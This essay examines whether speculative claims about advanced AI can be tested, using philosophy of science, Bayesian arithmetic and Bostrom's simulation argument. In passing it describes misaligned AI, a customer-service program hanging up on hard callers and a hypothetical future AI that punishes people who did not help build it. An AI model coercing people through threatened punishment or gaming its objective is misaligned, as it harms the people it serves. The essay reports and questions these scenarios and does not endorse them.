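# Whether Speculative Claims About Superintelligence Can Be Tested, and Motivated Reasoning in AI Communities

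## Three speculative claims and the ideas needed to judge them

Some of the most widely discussed claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern things nobody can observe today, either machines that nobody has built or a level of reality outside the one people live in. Supporters offer arguments for these claims more often than measurements, and critics often reply that no measurement could count against them. Philosophers of science have argued over that kind of objection at least since Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation. The dispute matters in practice because people have chosen careers, given money and asked governments for new laws based on such claims.

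This section uses three of these claims as examples: that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, that we live in a computer simulation, and that a future AI would punish people who did not help build it.

### The three claims

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual task. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or highly capable. For example, if a company trains a customer-service program to keep calls short and the program learns to hang up on people with difficult problems, the program is misaligned, even though it threatens nobody's life.

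The extinction argument combines the two ideas. Its best-known form is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which claims that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the current understanding of AI, every person on Earth will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and Nate Soares is its president. In outline, they argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will develop goals of their own, that these goals will conflict with human interests, and that humans would lose the conflict. Yudkowsky was pessimistic before the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and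 wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

The claim is conditional. A person can accept it and still expect humanity to survive as long as nobody builds the machine, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares write that the situation is not hopeless.

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. In *The Simulation Argument*, a newspaper version of his academic paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) told general readers that there is a significant probability that they are living in one. His scenario differs from the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep human brains in tanks to produce power, a plot he found ridiculous. Bostrom's scenario needs no brains in tanks, because the minds are part of the computation. The simulation hypothesis also differs from his simulation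 argument, which concludes that at least one of three propositions is true. The hypothesis is only one of the three, so a reader can accept the argument and still believe that we live in ordinary physical reality.

A retributive scenario is one in which a future AI punishes people for what they did or failed to do before it existed. The best-known is Roko's basilisk, which a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It is named after the legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts the hearer in danger. In the central passage, which the Alignment Forum's encyclopaedia-style article *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that a powerful and broadly benevolent AI may have committed itself to punish people who knew about threats to human survival and did not give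 all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected the punishment would give more, making a good outcome more likely. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way, though editors of RationalWiki, a sceptics' website, later took the post for an advertisement for Yudkowsky's plans for AI.

These claims differ a good deal in how many people endorse them. Yudkowsky and Soares assert theirs outright and say they are not exaggerating for effect. Bostrom asserted a probability. Hardly anyone seems to assert the basilisk. According to the Alignment Forum article, LessWrong users broadly rejected it at the time, and it became famous largely because Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which led outsiders to infer that the forum's members believed it. The article comes from the community whose reputation is at issue, so its account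 of what members believed deserves some caution. Still, the critics it answers had cited no evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban.

### The communities

Much of the argument over these claims takes place within a few overlapping groups. The LessWrong rationalists read and write on the forum of that name, which Yudkowsky founded, and they treat good reasoning, especially with probabilities, as a skill people can practise. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many people belong to both groups to some degree.

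In a 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 effective altruists, around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the survey, and Siobhan Ballan summarises it in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Respondents who were more engaged with the movement gave AI risks higher ratings. Involvement may make people worry more about AI, or people who already worry about AI may become more involved, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

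Staff at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earn their living building the systems in question. Some share the worries of the first two groups, and people move between the groups. Soares previously worked at Microsoft and Google, and Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

Academic machine-learning researchers study the same methods at universities. They publish at the same conferences as company staff, so the boundary between the two groups is hard to draw. Their opinions about the danger vary widely. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity will be extremely bad, for example human extinction. 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, while 25% gave 0%. These answers are several years old, and AI has advanced since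 then, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think now.

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster. They began gathering online in about 2022 under the name "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism. They tend to think that the extinction argument is unfounded and that the restrictions it inspires are the more serious danger. Some work at AI start-ups or invest in them, so this group also overlaps with the companies.

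### Credence and Bayes' rule

People in these groups often state their opinions as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, the median researcher of 2022 had a credence of 0.05 in an extremely bad outcome.

It is easy to make mistakes when comparing such numbers, because they may be answers to different questions. The extinction argument concerns what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence under present conditions. The survey question concerned the effect of advanced AI overall. Someone might give a credence of 0.9 to extinction if a superintelligence is built under those conditions, and 0.3 to anyone building one. If we ignore every other route to extinction by AI, her overall credence is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. She would therefore report a number well below one half even though she agrees with most of the extinction argument.

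Survey answers also depend on wording and sampling. The 2022 survey added two questions that named extinction explicitly, because the phrase "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous. The median answer was 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI, and 5% for human extinction from AI in general. The more specific cause received the higher number, possibly because different people answered the two questions. Since a change of question can move the median from 5% to 10%, a difference of that size means little.

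Bayes' rule states how a credence should change when new evidence arrives. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a claim against a stated rival before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

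Suppose a cyclist finds a soft tyre and considers two explanations, a puncture and a leaking valve. The valves on her bicycle leak often, so she puts the odds of a puncture at 1 to 3, which is a credence of 25%. She pumps up the tyre, and an hour later it is flat. She estimates that a puncture would flatten it that quickly 90% of the time and a leaking valve only 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, and the posterior odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2. A puncture is now twice as probable as a leaking valve, and her credence in it has risen from 25% to about 67%.

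The soft tyre she found in the morning did not help her choose between the two explanations, because both predict a soft tyre equally well. Its likelihood ratio was 1, so multiplying by it left the odds unchanged. An observation can therefore fit a claim perfectly and still not support it over a rival. This matters for speculative claims because their defenders can often point to facts that fit.

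The rule also explains how two people can agree about the evidence and remain far apart on a claim. Suppose one person has a credence of 5% in the claim and another has 95%, and both accept that a new experiment has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the claim's favour. The first person's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a credence of about 17%. The second person's odds rise from 19:1 to 76:1, a credence of nearly 99%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different credences. For a claim about an unprecedented event, there may be no agreed record of similar cases on which to base a starting credence.

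Evidence cannot change a credence of exactly 0 or 1. The quarter of respondents who gave 0% in 2022 would, if they meant it literally, keep that answer whatever they saw, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Most of them presumably meant a negligibly small probability. "Everyone dies" would be equally immune to evidence if read as a credence of exactly 1, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe their conclusion as the most direct extrapolation from current knowledge, and an extrapolation can change when the knowledge does.

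### Expected value

Decisions depend on what is at stake as well as on credences. Expected value combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $300 a year. An owner who cared only about averages would pay up to $300 a year for a device that removed the risk, even though she is almost certain that the house won't burn down that year.

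The same reasoning lets people support precautions against events they do not expect. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, wrote in an endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he doubts the current path of AI development will lead to human extinction. He still called for prudent steps against worst-case outcomes. Ballan reports that effective altruists who favour interventions with a low probability of success but a high impact were more likely to prioritise AI risks. Whether someone prioritises AI risk is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think catastrophe is.

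Expected value is unreliable when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can check them. The owner of the house can consult fire statistics, but someone worried about punishment by a future AI has no such record, and may be unable to say whether her credence should be one in a million or one in a trillion. That choice changes the expected loss by a factor of a million. Whoever describes the punishment can also make it as large as they like.

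### AI systems in late 2026

When Bostrom and Roko wrote, in 2003 and 2010, no AI system came near general competence, and the debate about superintelligence was almost entirely theoretical. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, began to get most of his everyday problems right in November 2025. He adds that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could both find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. His view of coding agents is one practitioner's judgement, but broader tests also show high but uneven ability. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the newest models on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra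 first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

None of this amounts to superintelligence. But the extinction argument includes claims about how AI systems acquire goals and whether developers can notice and correct the wrong ones, and researchers can now examine working systems for signs of both. The eleven fields that Kan and colleagues test include alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). In 2010 there was nothing comparable to test. How far findings about today's systems apply to far more capable ones is still disputed. It is harder to say what observation would count as evidence about the simulation hypothesis, or about the intentions of an AI that may never exist.

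People hold firm opinions on all three claims anyway, and some have money, status or their life's work at stake. Which parts of these claims can we test with evidence, and what influences people's beliefs about the rest?

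## What makes a claim testable

### Popper's criterion

Popper arrived at his criterion for scientific claims in Vienna in the winter of 1919–20. In his lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalls that admirers of Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and of Alfred Adler's rival psychology found confirmation wherever they looked. He once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child but readily explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

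Popper came to think that any behaviour would fit Adler's theory. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, an Adlerian can say that he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. If another man gives his life trying to save the child, the Adlerian can say that he also felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers can photograph those stars only during an eclipse, and then compare the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the pictures had shown no shift, the result would have refuted the theory.

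A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives the example "It will rain here tomorrow". It contrasts this with "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no observation could contradict. Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it.

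Popper meant the criterion to separate science from non-science, not truth from falsehood or sense from nonsense. He accepted that a pseudo-science may happen to hit on the truth, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* he also credits speculative ideas about atoms with helping science advance. His criterion therefore gives no grounds for dismissing an untestable claim as meaningless or false.

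### Existence claims and probability claims

The criterion works best for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. An existence claim such as "there is a black swan somewhere" can be proved by a single sighting, but a failed search doesn't refute it, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. Popper accepted that such claims can't be refuted. His example was the claim that some Latin formula, pronounced in the right manner, cures all diseases, which can't be refuted because nobody can try every formula in every pronunciation.

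An existence claim becomes falsifiable if someone adds a place and a time. "There is a black swan on this pond now" is easy to refute if it is false. The prediction that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence is unfalsifiable because it has no date. However long we wait, somebody might still build one later.

Claims about probability raise a different difficulty, because no outcome strictly contradicts them. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, though it does so only about once in a million attempts, so neither that sequence nor any other contradicts the claim that the coin is fair. Popper proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis ruled them out. But every particular sequence of twenty heads and tails is exactly as improbable as twenty heads, so if improbability alone were enough, we would have to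 reject the fair coin whatever happened. Twenty heads look suspicious because we can think of another explanation, a coin with two heads, that would make them certain.

Most opinions about advanced AI are claims about probability. If a researcher estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would contradict that estimate.

### Failed predictions and auxiliary assumptions

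Even a universal claim is harder to refute than the swan example suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, they need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they can blame one of these assumptions instead of the hypothesis. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

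The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the usual formulation of the Duhem-Quine problem in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004). If a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption together imply an observation that does not occur, logic shows only that they are not both true, not which one we should reject.

Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's theory of gravitation, and the solution was different each time. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from the theory. Some blamed the assumption that there were no further planets and worked out where another one would have to be. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the calculations, later tried the same remedy for Mercury, whose orbit also deviated. He proposed unseen matter near the sun, perhaps a planet, which became known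 as Vulcan. Nobody found it. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the deviation with general relativity.

Popper (1959) concedes in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because its defenders can always call the experiment unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. He therefore added rules for scientists. They should not invent an assumption just to save a theory, and they need a good reason to drop a hypothesis that has stood up to tests. Whether a claim is falsifiable then depends partly on how its supporters treat it. Proposing an unseen planet beyond Uranus was also a way to save a theory, so it is hard to say which rescues are acceptable.

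The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that we judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, over time. Its supporters refuse to give up a central set of claims, the "hard core", and adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after they happen. The Neptune adjustment was progressive because it led astronomers to an unknown planet. Critics such as Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so his standard does not settle when its supporters should abandon it. Outsiders can still ask them what their latest adjustment has predicted.

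Laudan (1983) doubted that any such repair would separate science from everything else. He argued that no proposed line would persuade most philosophers, and that none deserved to. Falsifiability, for example, would count the claim that the Earth is flat as scientific, because observation can falsify it and has. Pigliucci, who disputes Laudan's verdict, quotes his advice to drop words like "pseudo-science" and "unscientific". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* notes that "pseudoscience" has been a term of abuse throughout its history. Laudan still wanted to know whether a claim was well tested and well confirmed, and he thought people could find out without first deciding whether to call it science.

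Philosophers have not all followed him, but Boudry, in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, reports a growing consensus that no single criterion can distinguish science from non-science. He also separates the problem of telling science from pseudoscience from the "territorial" problem of telling it from other legitimate fields, such as philosophy. Bostrom's simulation argument is philosophy, so a critic who says it isn't science may be right without having found a flaw in it.

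### Testing a claim against a rival

Sober holds that we can test a claim only against a rival, by asking which of the two makes an observation more probable. The 1919 eclipse illustrates this, although Popper did not present it this way. In a footnote, Popper admits that about half of the shift in the stars' positions also follows from classical physics, if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. Eddington's team therefore had to measure the size of the shift, since a shift alone would not favour Einstein over Newton.

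On this view, a claim is testable if we could obtain some observation whose probability under the claim differs from its probability under a stated rival. "This coin is fair" is unfalsifiable, but a few tosses are usually enough to test it against "this coin has two heads".

Auxiliary assumptions cause trouble here as well. Someone who believes that a designer made the human eye can add that the designer wanted exactly this eye, which makes the observation certain under the claim. Sober disallows this because auxiliary assumptions need independent support, and the only ground for attributing that wish to the designer is the eye itself. Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, replies that Sober's restrictions are so weak that almost any theory passes. In a later version, *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* (2011), he adds the objection that the criterion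 has an odd consequence, since it implies that if one group is justified in believing a claim, every group is. These objections damage Sober's general definition more than they damage the practice of comparing rival claims. We can still ask how strongly an observation favours one claim over another, and what we had to assume to get that answer.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that comparison is not enough. Sober had asked whether a claim can be falsified if it only makes outcomes probable. In *Comment on Falsification* (2012), Mayo answers that it can, since otherwise scientists could hardly keep their critical attitude. By her standard, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. If one surveyor looks at a house from the road and another puts a moisture meter against every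 wall, both may report no damp, but only the second has severely tested the claim that the house is dry.

Severity also depends on how people choose the claims they test. Suppose a doctor checks twenty foods for a link with headaches, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If none of the foods has any effect and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only the one food that tested positive is therefore weak evidence of a link. Some philosophers reply that only the relation between the claim and the data matters, not how the doctor came to pick that food.

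Mayo's side of this dispute seems safer for judging speculative claims, because their defenders can search years of news for events that fit. Popper recalled that Marxists in Vienna found confirmation of their theory on every page whenever they opened a newspaper.

### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule turns these comparisons into changes of credence. Take a dam that may have a hidden crack. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An engineer has a credence of 10% that the dam is cracked, and the rival claim is that it is sound. The winter passes without any water seeping through. A cracked dam would get through such a winter without seepage 90% of the time, she thinks, and a sound one 99% of the time. Her new credence in the crack is

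(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.09 / 0.981 ≈ 9.2%

The quiet winter hardly changed her mind, because a cracked dam would probably have got through it too.

Suppose that instead of waiting she orders an ultrasound survey, which finds no fault. She estimates that the survey would miss a real crack 20% of the time and would correctly clear a sound dam 80% of the time. Her credence falls much further:

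(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

Neither observation contradicts the claim that the dam is cracked. Both count against it, and the survey counts for much more.

Seepage during the winter has a probability of 10% if the dam is cracked and 1% if it is sound, so seeing it would raise her credence that the dam is cracked from 10% to about 53%. A fault reported by the survey would raise it only to about 31%, because the survey gives a false alarm for one sound dam in five. Waiting through one winter is a strong test only if seepage appears, but if each winter is independent of the others, ten in a row without seepage would lower her credence to about 4%.

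The same arithmetic helps with the problem that Duhem and Quine raised. Suppose astronomers have a credence of 90% in a theory of gravitation and 60% in the independent assumption that they know all the planets. Together, the two imply an orbit that a planet then fails to follow. If this deviation is equally probable whether only the theory, only the assumption, or both are false, credence in the theory falls to about 78% and credence in the assumption to about 13%. The belief that was less certain at the start loses more credence, which fits how astronomers responded to the deviation of Uranus. The example also shows how repeated failures can weaken a well-supported theory even if no single failure is decisive.

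Such calculations are only as good as their estimates. A vague claim does not imply a definite probability for an observation, so its defenders can choose a number after they have seen the result. An engineer who is attached to the idea of a crack might look at the clean survey and decide that such surveys miss most cracks. Other people would notice the change if she had written down her estimates before the survey. "The claim is false" may also be too vague to serve as a rival, because it covers many possibilities, and each may make the observation more or less probable.

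### Four things people mean by "unfalsifiable"

People use the word "unfalsifiable" for at least four different situations.

Some claims can't be tested by any possible observation. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world began five minutes ago, with fossils, old newspapers and people who remember a past that never happened. Everything anyone could observe is as probable on this hypothesis as on the ordinary view, so no evidence can favor one over the other. Some versions of the simulation hypothesis are untestable for the same reason, though physicists have proposed tests of others.

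Sometimes a claim could be tested only by observations that nobody can make yet. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that chemical elements produce characteristic lines in a spectrum, and astronomers began to identify elements in starlight. Comte's mistake shows the risk of assuming that an observation that is impossible now will always be impossible.

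In other cases the decisive observation comes too late to act on. A stray dog bites a traveller and runs away. The claim that it infected her with rabies is falsifiable, because her staying healthy would eventually refute it. But if she is infected, she will find out for certain only when symptoms appear, and by then the disease is almost always fatal. Her doctor therefore vaccinates her at once, relying on what is known about rabies among dogs in the area.

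Finally, the decisive test may be disastrous if the claim is true. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. The only direct test was to explode a bomb. Before doing so, they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and die out. They set off the first bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

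The doctor and the physicists had evidence relevant to their claims before the decisive observation, but no evidence ever bears on the five-minute hypothesis. Someone who calls the extinction argument unfalsifiable should therefore say which of these situations they mean, and people disagree about whether any of them applies.

### Survival as evidence

No person could ever confirm a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to observe it, but survival can refute one. Suppose someone predicts that a certain machine will kill everybody within a year of being switched on. If engineers switch it on and people are still alive a year later, the prediction was wrong. Survival can refute this prediction only because it has a deadline and the machine was switched on. Our survival so far does not refute a claim about what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has built one.

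This also makes track records hard to interpret. Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed has failed, but people could never observe any other result, because nobody would be alive to record a success. The failures still count against those predictions and the methods that produced them, but they are weaker evidence about a new prediction that rests on a different cause.

Some people go further and argue that survivors can learn nothing from having survived, since they could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who finds herself alive after a firing squad of fifty marksmen fires. She could not have observed her own death, but it would be strange for her to ignore her survival for that reason, because it is far more probable if the marksmen meant to miss than if they meant to hit her. Philosophers disagree about how closely her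 case resembles that of a species looking back on its history.

### From "unfalsifiable" to "false"

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. For centuries Europeans believed that all swans were white. The claim that a black swan existed somewhere was unfalsifiable then, but it was true, and Dutch sailors found black swans in western Australia in 1697. Being unfalsifiable doesn't make Russell's hypothesis false either. If no observation bears on a claim, none bears on its denial. If that made the claim false, it would make the denial false too, and they can't both be false.

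We have more reason to be suspicious of a claim that is hard to test if people made it so in order to save it. Popper thought that Marx's early predictions were testable and that events had falsified them. Marx's followers, in his view, then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree. People who protect a theory this way give up the support that a successful prediction would have earned, and they give others a reason to doubt their judgement. The same suspicion is unfair to a claim that was hard to test from the start because of its subject.

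We can't always ignore a claim just because we can't yet confirm it. Ignoring the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago does no harm, because believing it would give a person no clear reason to live differently. But if a doctor waited to confirm rabies before treating patients who might have it, some of them would die.

Anyone who is highly confident of an untested claim needs some other source of support. The doctor has records of similar cases, and the physicists had a calculation based on theories that others had tested. Someone with neither may still have an argument whose premises we can examine one at a time, but the uncertainty in those premises accumulates. If we give each of five premises a credence of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones are true, our credence that all five are true should be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

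Confident disbelief also needs support. Popper thought it reasonable to reject the claim that a Latin formula cures all diseases because of everything people know about diseases, not because nobody could refute it. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so someone who is 99% sure that it would be harmless needs evidence or arguments strong enough to justify that number, and so does someone who is 99% sure that it would kill everyone.

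## The simulation argument, premise by premise

Bostrom set out the simulation argument in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. In his terms, a civilisation is "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical laws and limits on materials and energy allow. He argued that such a civilisation could run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of its own ancestors, and concluded that at least one of these propositions is true:

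1. Almost no civilisations at our level of technology reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in simulating their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom's conclusion is a disjunction, a claim of the form "A or B or C", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. If every civilisation destroys itself before it can build the necessary computers, the conclusion is true even though nobody lives in a simulation. To get from the conclusion to the simulation hypothesis, a person also has to reject the first two propositions.

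In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) writes that people often accept the argument and then say it is obvious which of its three propositions is true, but they pick different ones. He thinks many of them are overconfident, because nobody has strong evidence for or against any of the three.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom assumes that a mind could run on a computer. Philosophers call this assumption substrate independence, the idea that whether a system is conscious depends on how it processes information, not on whether it is made of cells or silicon.

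He also assumes that posthuman civilisations would have computing power to spare. He estimated that simulating the mental life of everyone in human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, based on 100 billion people living 50 years each, at 30 million seconds a year, with brains that perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Multiplying those figures gives a total about fifteen times larger, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the whole simulation in well under a thousandth of a second.

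This estimate covers little besides brains. Critics reply that no computer could simulate a whole universe, and Bostrom agrees that this may be impossible. But he says the simulators need only enough detail to convince the people inside, much as a video game draws only what the player can see.

The last assumption is what Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction *x* of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing in your experience suggests which group you belong to, your credence that you live in one should be *x*. By the same reasoning, if 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, and you have no other information about whether you carry it, your credence that you do should be 60%.

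### Working the formula

The argument can be written as a formula for the fraction of people who live in simulations:

f_sim = f_P · f_I · N / (f_P · f_I · N + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach a posthuman stage, and f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in simulating their ancestors. N is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The product f_P · f_I · N is the average number of simulated histories per civilisation, including those that run none. The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilisation's unsimulated history.

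Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and one in a hundred of those is interested, so f_P = f_I = 0.01. If each interested civilisation runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000), the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim = 100/101, or about 0.99. If N is only a thousand, the product is 0.1 and f_sim = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so changing N alone takes simulated people from nearly everyone to a small minority.

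The computing estimate shows how many simulations a civilisation *could* run, but N is how many it does run. A civilisation able to run a trillion might run only three. But if interested civilisations ran a trillion each, and one civilisation in a hundred became posthuman, simulated people would be a minority only if f_I were below one in ten billion, meaning that almost no posthuman civilisation was interested. In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), an exchange published by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Bostrom says that to get further we would have to think about the motives of advanced civilisations. He recommends diffidence about this, though not complete despair.

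Nobody knows the inputs, and that uncertainty changes the answer. Suppose you think the product is equally likely to be 0 (nobody ever runs a simulation) or 100. In the first case the fraction is 0, and in the second it is about 0.99. Your credence that you live in a simulation should then be

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100/101 ≈ 0.495

Averaging the inputs first overstates the probability of the simulation hypothesis. The average product is 50, which gives a probability of 50/51, or about 0.98, even though you think there is an even chance that no simulations exist.

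Some philosophers would defend the higher figure. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues for the simulation hypothesis itself, relying on the expected number of simulated people rather than a high proportion of them. In this example we expect 50 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so anyone who sets their credence by expected numbers would arrive at 98%. Whether this is the right method depends on an old dispute about whether your existence is evidence that the universe contains many people. If it is, you should favour the possibility with 100 simulations from the start, because it contains about a hundred times as many people. The calculation that gives 0.495 assumes that your existence is no evidence either way.

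### A gap in the original version

The formula counts histories, so it supports a conclusion about people only if the civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that don't.

Imagine a universe with two civilisations. One has a thousand trillion people over its history and dies out without becoming posthuman. The other has 100 billion people, becomes posthuman and simulates its history 100 times. Half of the civilisations became posthuman, so the product is 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 50, and the formula gives a simulated share of 98%. But the simulations contain 10 trillion people, and about 99% of all people lived outside them. All three propositions are false in this universe.

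Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported this problem in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* and offered two repairs. One adds the assumption that civilisations that never run many simulations don't have astronomically larger populations than those that do. The assumption allows a difference of up to a factor of a million. If civilisations that run simulations have typically had 100 billion people by the time they become posthuman, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the assumption to fail. A civilisation with a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total, and Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would either die out or develop the technology long before then.

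The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. We can rank everyone in a civilisation by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, and consider the person ranked billionth. Each history that gets this far contains exactly one such person, however large its total population. If most of these histories are simulated, then most people in that position live in simulations, and how long a civilisation lasted without running simulations no longer affects the count.

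An unrefereed draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, claims that an attempt to write both repairs in formal logic exposed further errors in them. It also says that vague expressions of size make the result sound more impressive than it is. That criticism seems fair, since "almost no civilisations" could mean one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and the worked examples above show how much the difference matters. But the gap itself looks minor, because it matters only in a rather peculiar universe.

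### Whether simulated people would be conscious

Many people doubt that a simulation could contain conscious beings. The philosopher John Searle liked to say that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Similarly, a simulated brain might reproduce everything a person says and does without experiencing anything. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory supports this doubt. According to the theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical organisation, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran.

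David Chalmers gives the best-known reply, a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, so you still say that you see colours and feel pain. If chips can't support consciousness, yours must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced or fade without your being able to notice or report it. Chalmers finds both implausible. But his case concerns chips wired together like a brain, and extending it to a program that calculates what such chips would do takes a further step. Someone who accepts Tononi's theory can grant that the chips are conscious and deny that the program is.

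This doubt matters because you know that you are conscious. If simulated people aren't, you can't be one of them, however many there are. The doubt also raises a fourth possibility, that many civilisations become posthuman and want to simulate their ancestors but can't make the simulated people conscious. All three propositions would then be false. Bostrom excludes this possibility by assuming substrate independence.

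Someone who is unsure of that assumption can include the doubt in her calculation. If her credence that she lives in a simulation would otherwise be 0.495, and her credence that simulations can be conscious is 0.7, the first figure falls to about 0.35 (0.495 × 0.7).

### Whether indifference is justified

Listeners often ask whether we might live early in history, before anyone has created simulated people. Bostrom replies that we might, but that nobody can tell from their own experience which generation they belong to. If everyone with experiences like ours guesses that they came before the simulations, almost all of them are wrong.

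The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepted much more of the argument than most critics do in *Are You a Sim?*, a reply to Bostrom published in the same journal and year as the original paper. He thought extinction, unexpected limits on computing and loss of interest in running simulations were all unlikely, so he expected simulated people to far outnumber the rest. He rejected only the step from that ratio to how confident we should be that we are simulated.

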